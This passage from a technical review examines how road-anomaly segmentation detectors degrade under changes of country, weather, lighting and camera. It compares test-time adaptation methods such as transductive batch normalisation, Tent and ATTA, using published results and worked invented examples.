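Mask-level detectors do much worse after training on Cityscapes than after training in India, but they still catch most of the anomaly pixels when the threshold allows 5% false positives. At that threshold, the share caught falls from 95.9% to 78.9% for RbA and from 96.9% to 79.1% for UNO. AP falls from 79.1% to 56.4% for RbA and from 71.4% to 55.5% for UNO. These losses are large, but less dramatic than on another measure from the same experiment, where the detectors look almost perfect after training in India and almost useless after training on Cityscapes.

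The supplement to *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns* explains why FPR95 looks so much worse. RbA and UNO reach about 80% recall with at most 15% false positives, then gain no more recall until the threshold is very low. Some objects score as low as ordinary parts of the street, and a threshold low enough to include them also includes most of the image. In this experiment, an FPR95 of 93% mainly reflects these low-scoring objects. A designer would probably choose a higher threshold and miss these objects.

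A small change in how a detector ranks pixels can also move FPR95 from 0% to 100%. If a detector ranks 96% of the anomaly pixels above every normal pixel and the other 4% below every normal pixel, its FPR95 is 0%, because it can reach 95% recall without the badly ranked pixels. If their share grows to 6%, FPR95 becomes 100%, although AUROC falls only from 96% to 94%. The rise from 3% to 93% therefore means that more than 5% of the anomaly pixels have become very hard to find, but we cannot tell from it how many more.

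Changing the training data had much less effect on how well UNO labelled the known classes. Its average IoU was 73.7% after training in India and 68.1% after training on Cityscapes. Laskar and colleagues also computed a stricter IoU that counts the detector's false alarms and misses as labelling errors. At the threshold that catches 95% of the anomalies, the stricter IoU was 68.4% after training in India but only 12.0% after training on Cityscapes, because the Cityscapes-trained detector marked most of the street as unknown. At the threshold that allows 5% false positives, the two figures were nearly equal (65.9% and 65.6%). A network can therefore label a foreign street fairly well even when its anomaly score no longer works at high recall.

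The pixel-level detectors do much better when they are tested only on the road. Laskar and colleagues explain that pixel-level scoring does not account for objects, so these detectors flag many random pixels in a cluttered scene. Restricting the test to the road removes most of the clutter, and road surfaces look similar in India and Germany. They attribute the good in-domain results of mask-level detectors to strong assumptions about objects, which help these detectors find a whole object at once. These assumptions may also make mistakes worse, because if the network confidently assigns a pile of stones to a known class, the whole pile gets a low anomaly score.

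JSR-Net supports this explanation, since it is pixel-level and lost only 3.5 points on the road. But PixOOD's stability may come from its features as well as its way of scoring. It compares pixels using features from a general-purpose network called DINOv2, while RbA and UNO use networks first trained on the ImageNet photo collection. Two other detectors did better on the road after training on Cityscapes instead of Indian images. FPR95 fell from 100% to 9.2% for DaCUP, which is pixel-level, and from 78.5% to 45.8% for the mask-level Mask2Anomaly. But both did so badly after training on Indian images that we can learn little from the comparison about the effect of changing country.

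Part of the loss may come from labelling conventions. ISSU counts traffic cones and short poles standing on the road as anomalies, and the Indian training images contain no such objects. Cityscapes has a class for poles, so a network trained on it may have learned to treat similar objects as known. It would then give a bollard a low anomaly score because of its training labels, regardless of how familiar the street looks. Laskar and colleagues do not report results by type of object, so their results do not show how large this effect is.

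### Low light and a cheaper camera

The ISSU images also allow a comparison between good daylight and what Laskar and colleagues call low light, which includes night, dawn, fog and rain. They left out snow because the source images with snow contained no anomalies. The next table gives FPR95 on the whole image for detectors trained on Indian images.

| Detector | Day | Low light | Both together |
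|---|---|---|---|
| RbA with outlier exposure | 3.4% | 74.4% | 3.9% |
| PEBAL with outlier exposure | 3.7% | 16.9% | 4.4% |
| RbA without it | 5.6% | 97.4% | 73.4% |
| EAM without it | 5.1% | 95.6% | 5.9% |
| PEBAL without it | 6.4% | 89.3% | 9.2% |
| PixOOD | 32.5% | 60.6% | 39.4% |

For EAM and UNO with outlier exposure, the paper prints identical low-light results, so at least one of those rows must be a mistake.

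These detectors were trained on low-light scenes, since 746 of the 3,436 training images belong to the same group, but that was evidently not enough. Darkness, glare and rain on the windscreen also remove detail from the image, and some objects may be hard to distinguish however the detector is trained. With outlier exposure, however, PEBAL lost far less accuracy than RbA, so the difficulty of the images can't fully explain the loss.

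A single FPR95 for a mixture of weather conditions can completely hide a detector's failure in the rarer ones. RbA with outlier exposure has an FPR95 of 3.9% on the full set but 74.4% in low light. Only 132 of the 980 images are in the low-light group, so the detector can miss many of their anomaly pixels and still catch 95% overall. Without outlier exposure, RbA and EAM have nearly the same error in each group, but their combined figures are 73.4% and 5.9%. Presumably RbA's missed pixels just exceed the 5% that the measure allows, and EAM's do not.

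As with the change of country, AP looks more stable. For RbA with outlier exposure, it falls only from 79.6% by day to 75.4% in low light. Most objects still rank near the top, while a minority drop to the level of the background.

The temporal part of ISSU was filmed with a consumer dashboard camera, which is worse than the cameras used for the training images. Even for detectors trained on images from India with outlier exposure and tested only on daylight frames, FPR95 rose from 3.4% to 23.0% for RbA, from 3.7% to 22.2% for PEBAL and from 2.8% to 41.8% for UNO. Laskar and colleagues attribute the loss to the sensor. However, this comparison is less controlled than the change of training data, because the video frames also show different scenes and, on average, smaller objects. Annotators labelled about ten frames per clip as the car approached the object, so the set includes distant views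 in which the object is tiny.

Combining the two changes made detection even worse. Across the daytime and low-light dashboard frames, RbA's FPR95 was 29.4% after training on data from India and 91.6% after training on Cityscapes.

### Real and generated bad weather

ComsAmy covers more severe weather than ISSU. Xia and colleagues split its 468 images into 250 in clear weather and 218 in adverse weather, and tested Cityscapes-trained detectors on each part. RPL, the newest of the three detectors below, adds a small module for unknown objects to a segmentation network that stays fixed.

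| Detector | AP, clear | AP, adverse | FPR95, clear | FPR95, adverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 32.9% | 19.3% | 68.3% | 83.1% |
| PEBAL | 40.4% | 21.3% | 55.4% | 84.2% |
| RPL | 65.4% | 49.7% | 43.6% | 61.4% |

FPR95 is 15 to 29 points higher on ComsAmy's adverse images than on its clear ones. Even on the clear images, PEBAL has an FPR95 of 55.4%, compared with 4.8% on the public Fishyscapes Lost & Found images. Deserts, forests and unusual objects may account for much of that difference. The clear and adverse images also show different places and objects, so weather is unlikely to be the only cause of the gap between them.

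Xia and colleagues averaged the results of RPL and Mask2Anomaly for each kind of weather. Night, frost and fog reduced accuracy relatively little, while sandstorms, blizzards and rain reduced it markedly. This ordering is tentative because the 218 images cover six kinds of bad weather, or about 36 images each. Weather may also coincide with landscape, since sandstorms tend to occur in deserts and blizzards in cold regions. Xia and colleagues list seven landforms, including highways, but give no separate results for them.

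The two tests used different detectors and possibly different densities of fog, which may explain why fog had only a mild effect in one while PEBAL collapsed in simulated smog in the other. A thin mist leaves a nearby animal and the road around it clearly visible, whereas a dense filter can change the colour and contrast of the whole image.

*DriveOSS* includes real snow, but in laser scans. Its test part has 16 drives, eight in clear weather and two each at night, under cloud, in rain and in snow. The two snow drives contain 352 scans, so any loss measured in snow would depend heavily on what happened to be on those routes. The training part has only one snow drive, with 212 scans. For the task that combines known classes with an outlier class, the benchmark chooses the threshold on a separate validation set and keeps it for the test. This is closer to a car's situation than the usual FPR95,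 although the validation set covers the same five conditions as the test.

Weather has a much weaker effect in ClimaOoD. Its images come from a generator that Liu and colleagues fine-tuned on driving scenes. A map of the known classes fixes the layout of each scene, a text prompt sets the weather, and a second step paints in an object such as a sofa or a horse. The table shows FPR95 for three of the six road types.

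| Detector | City, clear | City, adverse | Highway, clear | Highway, adverse | Tunnel, clear | Tunnel, adverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPL | 6.8% | 7.4% | 4.5% | 5.0% | 9.8% | 10.5% |
| UNO | 6.0% | 6.8% | 4.8% | 5.4% | 10.4% | 11.2% |
| Mask2Anomaly | 21.0% | 22.0% | 19.5% | 20.5% | 28.0% | 29.0% |
| RbA | 23.0% | 25.0% | 20.0% | 22.0% | 35.0% | 37.0% |

Adverse weather raises FPR95 by 0.4 to 2 points across all six types of road. Highways are slightly easier than city streets for every detector. The type of road often matters more than the weather. For example, RPL's FPR95 in clear weather ranges from 2.4% on residential streets to 11.0% at petrol stations.

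Liu and colleagues write that average FPR95 rises from 7.8% in clear weather to 11.0% in adverse weather, but the average over all detectors and road types in their table rises only from 14.5% to 15.4%. The printed averages for individual detectors also do not match the rows they summarize. For example, RbA's printed average is 22.0%, but its rows average 24.4%. These inconsistencies make the exact size of the effect unreliable.

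Several features of the test set could explain why the effect is small. Liu and colleagues picked the 1,200 images by hand from a larger set and favoured those with clear annotations, which may have excluded scenes where snow or fog hides the objects. The adverse group also pools several kinds of weather, so including mild conditions can make the effect of severe ones harder to see. The clear-weather images are generated too, so they already differ from Cityscapes. RbA starts at 23% on generated city streets in clear weather, far above its results on many real photographs.

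### Results on different test sets

Many papers compare a detector's result on a test set that resembles Cityscapes with its result on one that does not, often Fishyscapes Lost & Found and RoadAnomaly. The first four rows below come from Gao and colleagues, and the last four come from Liu and colleagues, who list them as the detectors' original results. All figures are FPR95.

| Detector | Fishyscapes Lost & Found | RoadAnomaly |
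|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 40.6% | 71.4% |
| Maximum logit | 42.2% | 70.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 11.2% | 81.1% |
| PEBAL | 4.8% | 44.6% |
| RPL | 2.5% | 17.8% |
| Mask2Anomaly | 9.3% | 13.9% |
| UNO | 6.9% | 6.9% |
| RbA | 4.0% | 6.1% |

The most striking case is the Mahalanobis distance, which was far better than the softmax score on Lost & Found but worse on RoadAnomaly. A plausible reason is that RoadAnomaly's web photographs come from other cameras and landscapes, so almost every pixel may be far from the Cityscapes class averages.

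Lost & Found and RoadAnomaly differ in their anomalous objects as well as their scenes. Anomalies fill 0.23% of the pixels in Lost & Found and 9.9% in RoadAnomaly, so random guessing would give an average precision (AP) of about 0.3% on the first and at least 10% on the second. The Mahalanobis distance's AP of 14.4% on RoadAnomaly is therefore much closer to guessing than its 56.6% on Lost & Found.

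FPR95 does not depend on the share of anomalies, but it can depend on their size. In the ISSU tests, Laskar and colleagues compared region-level F1 scores, which combine precision and recall over connected regions (higher is better), for four sizes of object. From the smallest to the largest, RbA with outlier exposure scored 12%, 33%, 71% and 70%. PixOOD scored 22%, 44%, 51% and 20%, doing about as badly on very large objects as on tiny ones. The larger objects in RoadAnomaly should therefore make it easier for a mask-level detector, but they may make it harder for a pixel-level one such as the Mahalanobis distance. The jump from 11% to 81% therefore can't be attributed to a new environment alone.

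### Why some detectors lose almost nothing

The problem remains for RbA and UNO, in the last two rows, even though they do almost as well on RoadAnomaly as on Lost & Found. On Indian streets, the two detectors, also trained on Cityscapes, have an FPR95 of 81% and 93% respectively. On the Indian road surface alone, RbA's FPR95 is 69%, compared with 0.04% on RoadObstacle21, a similar test that includes frost and night.

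Mask-level detectors propose whole regions, so they can pick out the animal or rock that often fills a large part of a clear picture in RoadAnomaly. ISSU's Indian street scenes contain many small objects among vehicles, pedestrians and roadside stalls, and the FPR95 threshold has to be low enough to include most of them. RoadObstacle21 also has small objects, but Laskar and colleagues rate its scenes as free of clutter and ISSU's as highly cluttered.

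The way the detectors were selected also affects the comparison. Laskar and colleagues chose them because they were among the best on the *SegmentMeIfYouCan* leaderboard. Researchers have had years to compare designs on that benchmark and on RoadAnomaly, and a design that happens to suit those images is more likely to rank highly. It would then score lower on a new collection even if the new scenes were no harder. Good results on the older sets are real, but they are weaker evidence of how a detector will perform on unfamiliar streets than their low error rates suggest.

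The strength of the change also matters. In the same experiment, blur added half a point to PEBAL's FPR95 and simulated smog added 90 points. ClimaOoD's generated weather may simply shift the network's features by an amount closer to blur's than to smog's. Without some measure of how strong the change is, a carmaker can't use either result to predict how a detector will perform in a particular snowstorm.

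Gao and colleagues did not include RbA or UNO in their smog test, so it is unclear how these detectors would perform in smog, despite their low error on RoadAnomaly. For RbA, the low-light results from India are the closest substitute. Its FPR95 in low light was more than 20 times as high as by day, even when it was trained with outlier exposure and low-light images.

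## Shifted statistics inside the network and adaptation during use

Smog harms an anomaly detector partly because its network rescales every new image using averages saved during training. A car can replace these averages while driving, without any labelled images. In simulated smog, this almost completely restores the performance of the detector PEBAL, but on clear streets it can make PEBAL much worse.

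### What the network stores

A layer of an image network produces many feature maps. Each is a grid of numbers that shows how strongly each part of the image matches some learned pattern. Batch normalisation, which Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced to speed up training, rescales each feature map. For a value x in the map, it computes

x̂ = (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

y = γ · x̂ + β

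μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the map's values, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The network learns the scale γ and the shift β along with its other weights, and passes y to the next layer.

During training, the network computes μ and σ² from the current small batch of images. Ioffe and Szegedy wanted the trained network's output for an image to depend on that image alone, so it uses one fixed μ and σ² per feature map, averaged over the training batches. If the training images are from Cityscapes, these values reflect dry streets in daylight, recorded with one particular camera.

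Fog reduces contrast, snow brightens the ground, and a new camera may change colours and sharpness. The feature maps then have a different mean and spread, but the network still subtracts the mean and divides by the spread from training. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues point out in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020) that the normalised values no longer have zero mean and unit variance, which every later layer relies on.

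### One feature map in smog

In an invented example, a feature map has a stored mean of 10 and a stored standard deviation of 2. A clear image is half road and half buildings, apart from a small unknown object. Road pixels have the value 12, building pixels 8 and object pixels 10. The network has only two classes, road and building, and computes their logits as 5x̂ and −5x̂. Smog then turns every value x into 0.25x + 8.5.

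| Pixel | Clear: x | Clear: x̂ | Clear: top logit | Smog: x | Smog: x̂ with stored values | Smog: top logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 12 | 1 | 5 | 11.5 | 0.75 | 3.75 |
| Building | 8 | −1 | 5 | 10.5 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Unknown object | 10 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

In clear weather, the object has the lowest top logit, so the maximum-logit score correctly ranks it as the most anomalous. In smog, the buildings have a lower top logit than the object, and the network labels them as road. A distance-based score also ranks the buildings as more anomalous than the object in smog. The stored class centres are 1 for road and −1 for buildings, and a building pixel lies 0.75 from the nearest centre, while an object pixel lies 0.5 away.

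Zhang and colleagues describe a logit as a measure of how close a pixel's features are to a prototype of the class, so features that drift away from all prototypes get lower logits. The drift can also produce high logits for the wrong class, which would hide an object. Zhang and colleagues suspect that logits are generally less reliable after a change of environment. Subtracting the lowest logit reduced false alarms on Lost & Found, but on RoadAnomaly it gave an FPR95 of 43.4%, worse than the 38.1% for energy.

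Recomputing the mean and spread from the smoggy image solves the problem in this example. The image's mean is 11 and its standard deviation is 0.5, so the road returns to 1, the buildings to −1 and the object to 0. The correction is exact because the invented smog only shifts and shrinks the values. Schneider and colleagues state the same condition for real networks, where normalisation can remove a shift that affects only means and variances. Rescaling cannot recover a kerb that snow has covered.

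### Errors that build up from layer to layer

Most networks follow normalisation with a function that sets negative values to zero. In the example, this function would make the feature map zero for buildings in clear weather but leave it active at every pixel in smog. The next layer then receives a pattern that did not occur in training and normalises the result using its own outdated mean and spread.

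Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, tested whether it was enough to correct the statistics in the last normalisation layer. They used the test images' statistics in that layer and stored statistics in all the earlier ones. The network did worse than with stored statistics in every layer, which they attribute to the mismatch accumulated in the earlier layers.

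The size of the mismatch can also indicate how much accuracy a network has lost. Schneider and colleagues measured the distance between the stored statistics and those of altered photographs, averaged it over all layers, and found that it correlated with classification error. They could estimate accuracy to within about 1–2 percentage points for the same kind of alteration, but only to within 5–15 points when they carried the estimate over from another alteration in the same category, such as weather. A carmaker could compute this distance from unlabelled images of a snowstorm, but would need to test separately whether it is linked to a detector's FPR95.

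### Using the test image's own statistics

Transductive batch normalisation (TBN) discards the stored μ and σ² and computes new ones from the images in use. Nado and colleagues call it prediction-time batch normalisation and describe it as a one-line code change. Schneider and colleagues tested it on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with 15 kinds of artificial damage, including fog, frost and snow. A standard network classified 39.2% of the images correctly with its stored statistics and 50.7% with new ones. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) also found a significant improvement.

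Both teams mostly computed the new statistics from many images with the same damage. Nado and colleagues needed about 100 images to get most of the benefit. Schneider and colleagues needed about eight to beat the stored statistics, or one if they blended the two sources. With n test images, their blended mean is

μ̄ = N/(N + n) · μ_stored + n/(N + n) · μ_test

and they blend the variances in the same way. N sets how many images the stored statistics count for. With N = 16 and a single test image, the new mean has a weight of only 1/17, or 6%, but that was already enough to help.

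Replacing the statistics can lower accuracy when the environment has not changed. On ImageNet-v2, a new set of photographs chosen to resemble those in ImageNet, Nado and colleagues saw accuracy fall from 62.0% to 58.3%. Ioffe and Szegedy had rejected statistics from a single image for a related reason. Normalizing with them discards the absolute scale of the values, which may carry information.

On a clear highway, the invented feature map might have 90% road pixels and 10% building pixels, still with values of 12 and 8. The image's mean is then 11.6 and its standard deviation is 1.2. With these statistics, the road's x̂ falls from 1 to 0.33 and its top logit from 5 to 1.7. The object's x̂ becomes −1.33, which gives it a building logit of 6.7. TBN has made ordinary road look anomalous and an unknown object look familiar, only because the image contains more road than the average training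 image.

Gao and colleagues measured this with PEBAL, processing one image at a time as a car would. On FS Static-C, their altered copy of Fishyscapes Static, TBN reduced FPR95 from 97.17% to 4.26%. But on Lost & Found, whose streets resemble those in Cityscapes, it raised FPR95 from 4.76% to 29.37%.

TBN also worsened PEBAL's FPR95 on RoadAnomaly, where the scenes do differ from Cityscapes, from 44.58% to 59.43%, although AP rose slightly, from 45.1% to 47.8%. A single photograph of a mountain road or a field probably has unusual statistics partly because of what it shows, so TBN can introduce new errors while correcting for the change in appearance.

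### Making the network more confident

Tent, short for test entropy, takes μ and σ² from the test images, as TBN does, and also changes some of the network's weights (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020). It is based on the observation that low-entropy predictions tend to be correct and that stronger image damage raises entropy. After each batch, Tent adjusts the scales γ and shifts β in the normalisation layers to lower the entropy of the network's predictions. These scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the network's weights. On ImageNet-C, Tent reduced the error from 49.9% with TBN to 44.0%.

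Wang and colleagues note that Tent's objective has a trivial solution for a single prediction, which is to give all the probability to the class that is already most probable. To prevent this, they optimise many predictions together with shared weights. Even so, Tent increased the error from 71.3% to 79.8% on one difficult change, from handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers.

For anomaly detection, the more serious problem is that high entropy is evidence of an unknown object. If fₖ is a pixel's logit for class k, pₖ its probability and H its entropy, then the gradient that Tent uses is

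∂H/∂fₖ = −pₖ · (log pₖ + H)

The comparison of scores used invented logits of (10, 2, 1) for a clear road, (5, 3, 2) for an unknown object and (4, 3, 2) for a snowy road. The gradient for the top logit is about −0.004 on the clear road, −0.30 on the object and −0.28 on the snowy road. Each object pixel therefore changes the shared weights about 80 times as strongly as a clear road pixel, and in the same direction as a snowy road pixel. The objective raises the top logit of both the object and the snowy road, even though only the snowy road should become more familiar.

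Gao and colleagues give this as a reason for Tent's poor results with PEBAL, but it seems to explain little of the loss in their experiments. Tent's FPR95 was 60.0% on RoadAnomaly, compared with 59.43% for TBN alone, and 29.54% on Lost & Found, compared with 29.37%. Most of the harm therefore came from replacing the statistics. However, they gave Tent only one update per image and then restored the original weights, so these results do not show what would happen if a car's network kept updating to lower entropy over a long drive.

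### Estimating the shift before correcting it

Anomaly-aware test-time adaptation (ATTA), the method that Gao and colleagues propose, uses the image's own statistics only to the extent that they differ from the stored ones. For each of the network's normalisation layers l, it computes the mean μₗ(x) and standard deviation σₗ(x) of the test image x. It then treats these and the stored values as two bell curves and adds up the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another:

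D(x) = Σₗ KL( N(μₗ(x), σₗ(x)) ‖ N(μₗ, σₗ) )

For two bell curves with means m₁ and m₂ and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the divergence is log(s₂/s₁) + (s₁² + (m₁ − m₂)²)/(2s₂²) − ½. A sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, turns D(x) into a probability that the image comes from an unfamiliar environment:

p = sigmoid((D(x) + a) / b)

Gao and colleagues set a and b using the variation of these statistics in the training data, so that an image far from that data gets a high p. The network then normalises the image with

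μ̂ₗ = p · μₗ(x) + (1 − p) · μₗ

σ̂ₗ² = p · σₗ²(x) + (1 − p) · σₗ²

In the invented feature map, the divergence is 1.04 for the smoggy street and 0.51 for the clear highway. With a = −0.8 and b = 0.1, also invented, p is 92% in smog and 5% on the highway. The table shows the resulting top logits.

| Pixel | Smog, stored statistics | Smog, mixed statistics | Highway, image's statistics | Highway, mixed statistics |
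|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 3.75 | 3.9 | 1.7 | 4.9 |
| Building | 1.25 | 2.8 | 15 | 5.3 |
| Unknown object | 2.5 | 0.5 | 6.7 | 0.2 |

The object has the lowest top logit in both mixed columns, as it should. The example depends on the smog causing a larger divergence than the highway's unusual mix of classes. If a and b were badly chosen, or if the weather changed only slightly while the scene changed a lot, the mixture would favor the wrong statistics.

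### Training on its own labels

After correcting the statistics, ATTA updates the network's final classification block to separate known classes from anomalies more clearly. It first converts each pixel's anomaly score Gᵢ into a probability qᵢ:

qᵢ = sigmoid((Gᵢ − m) / s)

m is the point where the two fitted bell curves cross, and s is the standard deviation of the image's scores. Gao and colleagues start fitting the upper curve at the rightmost peak in the score distribution, because several lower peaks may belong to known classes.

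Pixels with qᵢ below 0.3 get the pseudo-label tᵢ = 0 (normal), those with qᵢ above 0.6 get tᵢ = 1 (anomaly), and the update ignores the rest. These limits correspond to scores that are more than 0.85 standard deviations below the crossing point and more than 0.41 above it. If F꜀ᵢ is the network's probability for known class c at pixel i, ATTA minimises

−Σᵢ [ (1 − tᵢ) · Σ꜀ F꜀ᵢ · log(F꜀ᵢ · (1 − qᵢ)) + λ · tᵢ · log qᵢ ]

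This makes the class prediction more confident and lowers the anomaly probability for pixels labelled normal, and raises the anomaly probability for pixels labelled anomalous. The weight λ is the number of normal pseudo-labels divided by the number of anomalous ones, so that a small object counts as much as the rest of the image. With 3,000 anomalous and 997,000 normal labels, λ is about 332.

This weight matters most for small objects. On Lost & Found, PEBAL had an FPR95 of 4.76% without adaptation and 4.48% with ATTA. Removing the weight from ATTA's self-training raised the FPR95 to 6.28%, which is worse than with no adaptation.

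ATTA makes one update per image and then restores the original weights before the next image.

### Results with PEBAL

The table gives PEBAL's FPR95 with each kind of adaptation. Gao and colleagues report two different results for TBN and Tent on the original Fishyscapes Static images without explaining why, so the table lists both.

| Test set | No adaptation | TBN | Tent | ATTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
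| Fishyscapes Static | 1.52% | 2.33% or 4.05% | 4.09% or 4.17% | 1.15% |
| FS Static-C | 97.17% | 4.26% | 4.43% | 2.94% |
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | 4.76% | 29.37% | 29.54% | 4.48% |
| RoadAnomaly | 44.58% | 59.43% | 60.0% | 33.59% |

On FS Static-C, all three methods recover most of the lost performance. With smog alone, ATTA reduced the FPR95 from 91.8% to 3.5%, and on the mixed set it raised the average IoU for known classes from 58.8% to 85.6%. This is strong evidence that outdated statistics caused most of PEBAL's failure in simulated smog. ATTA's main advantage is that it avoids the harm that TBN and Tent do on the other sets.

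Weaker detectors also recovered on FS Static-C, but only to about the level they had on the original images. FPR95 fell from 100% to 22.6% for maximum softmax probability (24.0% on the original images) and from 89.9% to 18.6% for energy (17.8% on the original images).

Gao and colleagues also tested parts of ATTA separately on RoadAnomaly.

| Statistics for normalisation | Further training on each image | AP | FPR95 |
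|---|---|---|---|
| Stored | None | 45.1% | 44.58% |
| Stored | ATTA's self-training | 48.1% | 43.66% |
| Image's own | None (TBN) | 47.8% | 59.43% |
| Image's own | ATTA's self-training | 48.7% | 57.03% |
| Mixed | None | 55.8% | 37.48% |
| Mixed | Lower entropy over known classes | 54.6% | 39.28% |
| Mixed | ATTA's self-training | 59.1% | 33.59% |

Mixing the statistics accounts for about seven of the 11 points by which ATTA reduces the FPR95. Self-training lowers the FPR95 by nearly four points after the mixing, but by less than one with the stored statistics. This is probably because the pseudo-labels come from the anomaly score, so they are more often correct once mixing has improved that score.

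The sixth row is the clearest test of the objection to Tent, because it keeps the mixed statistics and changes only the training. Lowering entropy over the known classes raised the FPR95 by 1.8 points compared with no further training, so it damages the detector, but far less than using the wrong statistics does.

### How far the improvement holds

Gao and colleagues chose ATTA's settings on FS Static-C and kept them for all other test sets. The fall from 97.17% to 2.94% was therefore measured on the same 30 altered images that guided the design, and is weak evidence of how the method would do in a new kind of smog. They also tuned Tent's learning rate on this set, so the comparison between the two methods is still fair. The alterations affect the whole image, which suits a method that corrects one mean and one spread per feature map.

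The results on RoadAnomaly and on two public benchmarks are better evidence, because the settings were not chosen using these images. In the *SegmentMeIfYouCan* test, which the organisers ran on hidden labels, ATTA reduced PEBAL's FPR95 from 40.8% to 31.6% on RoadAnomaly21 and from 12.7% to 2.8% on RoadObstacle21. AP on RoadObstacle21 rose from 5.0% to 76.5%. On the online Lost & Found test, FPR95 fell from 7.6% to 4.7%.

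However, the gains depend on the detector. With the energy detector, the FPR95 fell only from 70.2% to 62.6% on RoadAnomaly and rose from 41.8% to 43.3% on Lost & Found. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a good network to start from.

Even the best of these results, an FPR95 of 33.59% on RoadAnomaly, would not be good enough for a car, because the detector would still flag a third of the normal pixels. Changes to training have produced lower rates. Gao and colleagues' *Generalize or Detect?* reports 17.74% for RPL and 16.08% for its own detector on the same type of network, and neither adapts during use.

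Adaptation also makes the detector slower and increases its memory use. On an Nvidia Titan Xp, a graphics card from 2017, processing an image of about two million pixels took 1.2 seconds without adaptation, 2.7 seconds with ATTA and 5.1 seconds with Tent. In that time, a car at 50 km/h travels about 17 metres without adaptation and 38 metres with ATTA. Newer hardware would shorten all of these times, but the relative slowdown matters if the detector already uses most of the available computing power. Memory use rose from 1.2 gigabytes without adaptation to 3.4 with ATTA and 12.8 with Tent.

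Most of ATTA's extra time goes into measuring the shift, not into the update. Without this measurement, it took 1.5 seconds per image. Gao and colleagues suggest measuring the shift once and reusing the result for later images from the same environment. A car in steady snow could do this, but it would need to detect when it enters a tunnel.

### Networks without batch normalisation

Many newer segmentation networks are transformers. These usually use layer normalisation, which computes the mean and spread from the current input and stores neither, so TBN has nothing to replace. Gao and colleagues argue that such networks are inherently more stable when the environment changes.

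Schneider and colleagues offer a less optimistic explanation. They trained a standard network with group normalisation, which also stores no training statistics, and compared it with the batch-normalised version on ImageNet-C. The error, measured relative to that of an older reference network, was 72.4% with group normalisation, 76.7% with stored batch statistics and 62.2% with adapted batch statistics. They conclude that networks without batch normalisation still undergo an internal shift, but one that is harder to correct because it is no longer visible in a few stored numbers.

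Segmenter's result on road scenes fits this view. It is a transformer with layer normalisation, and with the energy score and no adaptation its FPR95 on RoadAnomaly was 19.76%, well below that of PEBAL with ATTA. But the original RbA also uses a transformer with layer normalisation, and RbA's FPR95 was 80.7% on Indian streets after training on Cityscapes. If Laskar and colleagues used the same kind of network in that test, outdated batch statistics cannot explain the loss in performance.

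ATTA's self-training can still run on a network without batch normalisation. With Segmenter and the energy score, it raised AP from 75.6% to 84.8% but reduced FPR95 only from 19.76% to 18.56%. The self-training seems to improve the ranking of the highest-scoring pixels much more than it helps with the hardest objects.

Very large training sets can also make adaptation unnecessary. Schneider and colleagues found that adapted statistics improved a network trained on ImageNet by 9.9 points, but made no difference to the same architecture trained on 3.5 billion Instagram photographs. They made a larger network with the same training 1.6 points worse. Nado and colleagues also found that adaptation worsened the results of a network trained on 300 million additional images. They suggest that its stored statistics already reflected many kinds of image damage.

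### Newer methods

*Test-Time Modification* (2025) changes the image and leaves the network as it is, which avoids the question of normalisation. An image generator transforms a night or bad-weather scene to look more like the training images, and a further step fuses the results pixel by pixel. The experiments include both older networks and Mask2Former, the basis of RbA, but they measure accuracy only on known classes. A generator that redraws a snowy street as a summer one could also redraw a mattress on the road as asphalt, and this measure would not count the error.

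*TestMate* (2026) adapts a segmentation network to each incoming image under limits on memory and computation, with help from a small general-purpose vision network. It addresses the same symptoms, as a change of environment produces high-entropy predictions, noisy regions and distorted object shapes. It also aims to label known classes correctly. Smoothing away a noisy region can correct the labels on a known car in fog, but it could also remove a small patch of uncertain pixels on the road that may be lost cargo.

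Two other methods from 2026 do adapt anomaly detectors. *Learning Topology-Aware Representations via Test-Time Adaptation for Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) argues that earlier methods can break up the shape of a defect because they rely on confidence thresholds or lower entropy pixel by pixel. Its method, TopoTTA, varies the threshold on the anomaly score map and looks for structures, such as connected regions, that persist. It uses these as pseudo-labels to train a small classifier and keeps the main network fixed.

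Zia, Ali and colleagues (2026) use a similar idea in *Test-Time Adaptation for Anomaly Segmentation via Topology-Aware Optimal Transport Chaining*, and also match structures from one threshold to the next to find the stable ones. They report gains in average F1 over the strongest competing methods of up to 24.1% on two-dimensional images and up to 10.2% on three-dimensional data.

Both methods avoid choosing pseudo-labels with a single cut-off, which could make them less sensitive to an overall rise in scores. But they were tested on general anomaly benchmarks and defects, not on driving in bad weather. A snowdrift or large puddle on a road can also form a connected region that persists over many thresholds, so a stable shape alone would not show that a region is an unknown object.

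### Adapting to the hazard

An adapting detector learns from the images it is supposed to check, so a hazard in those images can influence the adaptation. In ATTA, this can happen in two places.

First, a large anomaly can distort the estimate of the shift. Suppose that a horse stands close to the camera in clear weather and fills 30% of the image, with road and buildings filling the rest equally. The horse has the value 4 in the invented feature map. The image's mean is then 8.2 and its standard deviation about 3.2, so the divergence is 0.72 and p rises to 32%, although the environment has not changed. With the mixed statistics, the horse's x̂ moves from −3 to −2.2, and its squared distance from the nearest class centre falls from 4 to 1.5. The horse looks more familiar because its own features contributed to the new mean and spread. ATTA's gains on RoadAnomaly, where anomalies fill 9.9%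 of the pixels, suggest that the benefit of adaptation outweighs this effect in practice, but the effect is a particular concern for very close objects, which are the most urgent to detect.

ATTA's pseudo-labels can also be wrong. If an object gets a low score because the network confidently labels it as road, ATTA marks its pixels as normal and the update lowers their scores further. In a snowy image without anomalies, the upper bell curve may fit the snow, and the update would then raise the snow's scores.

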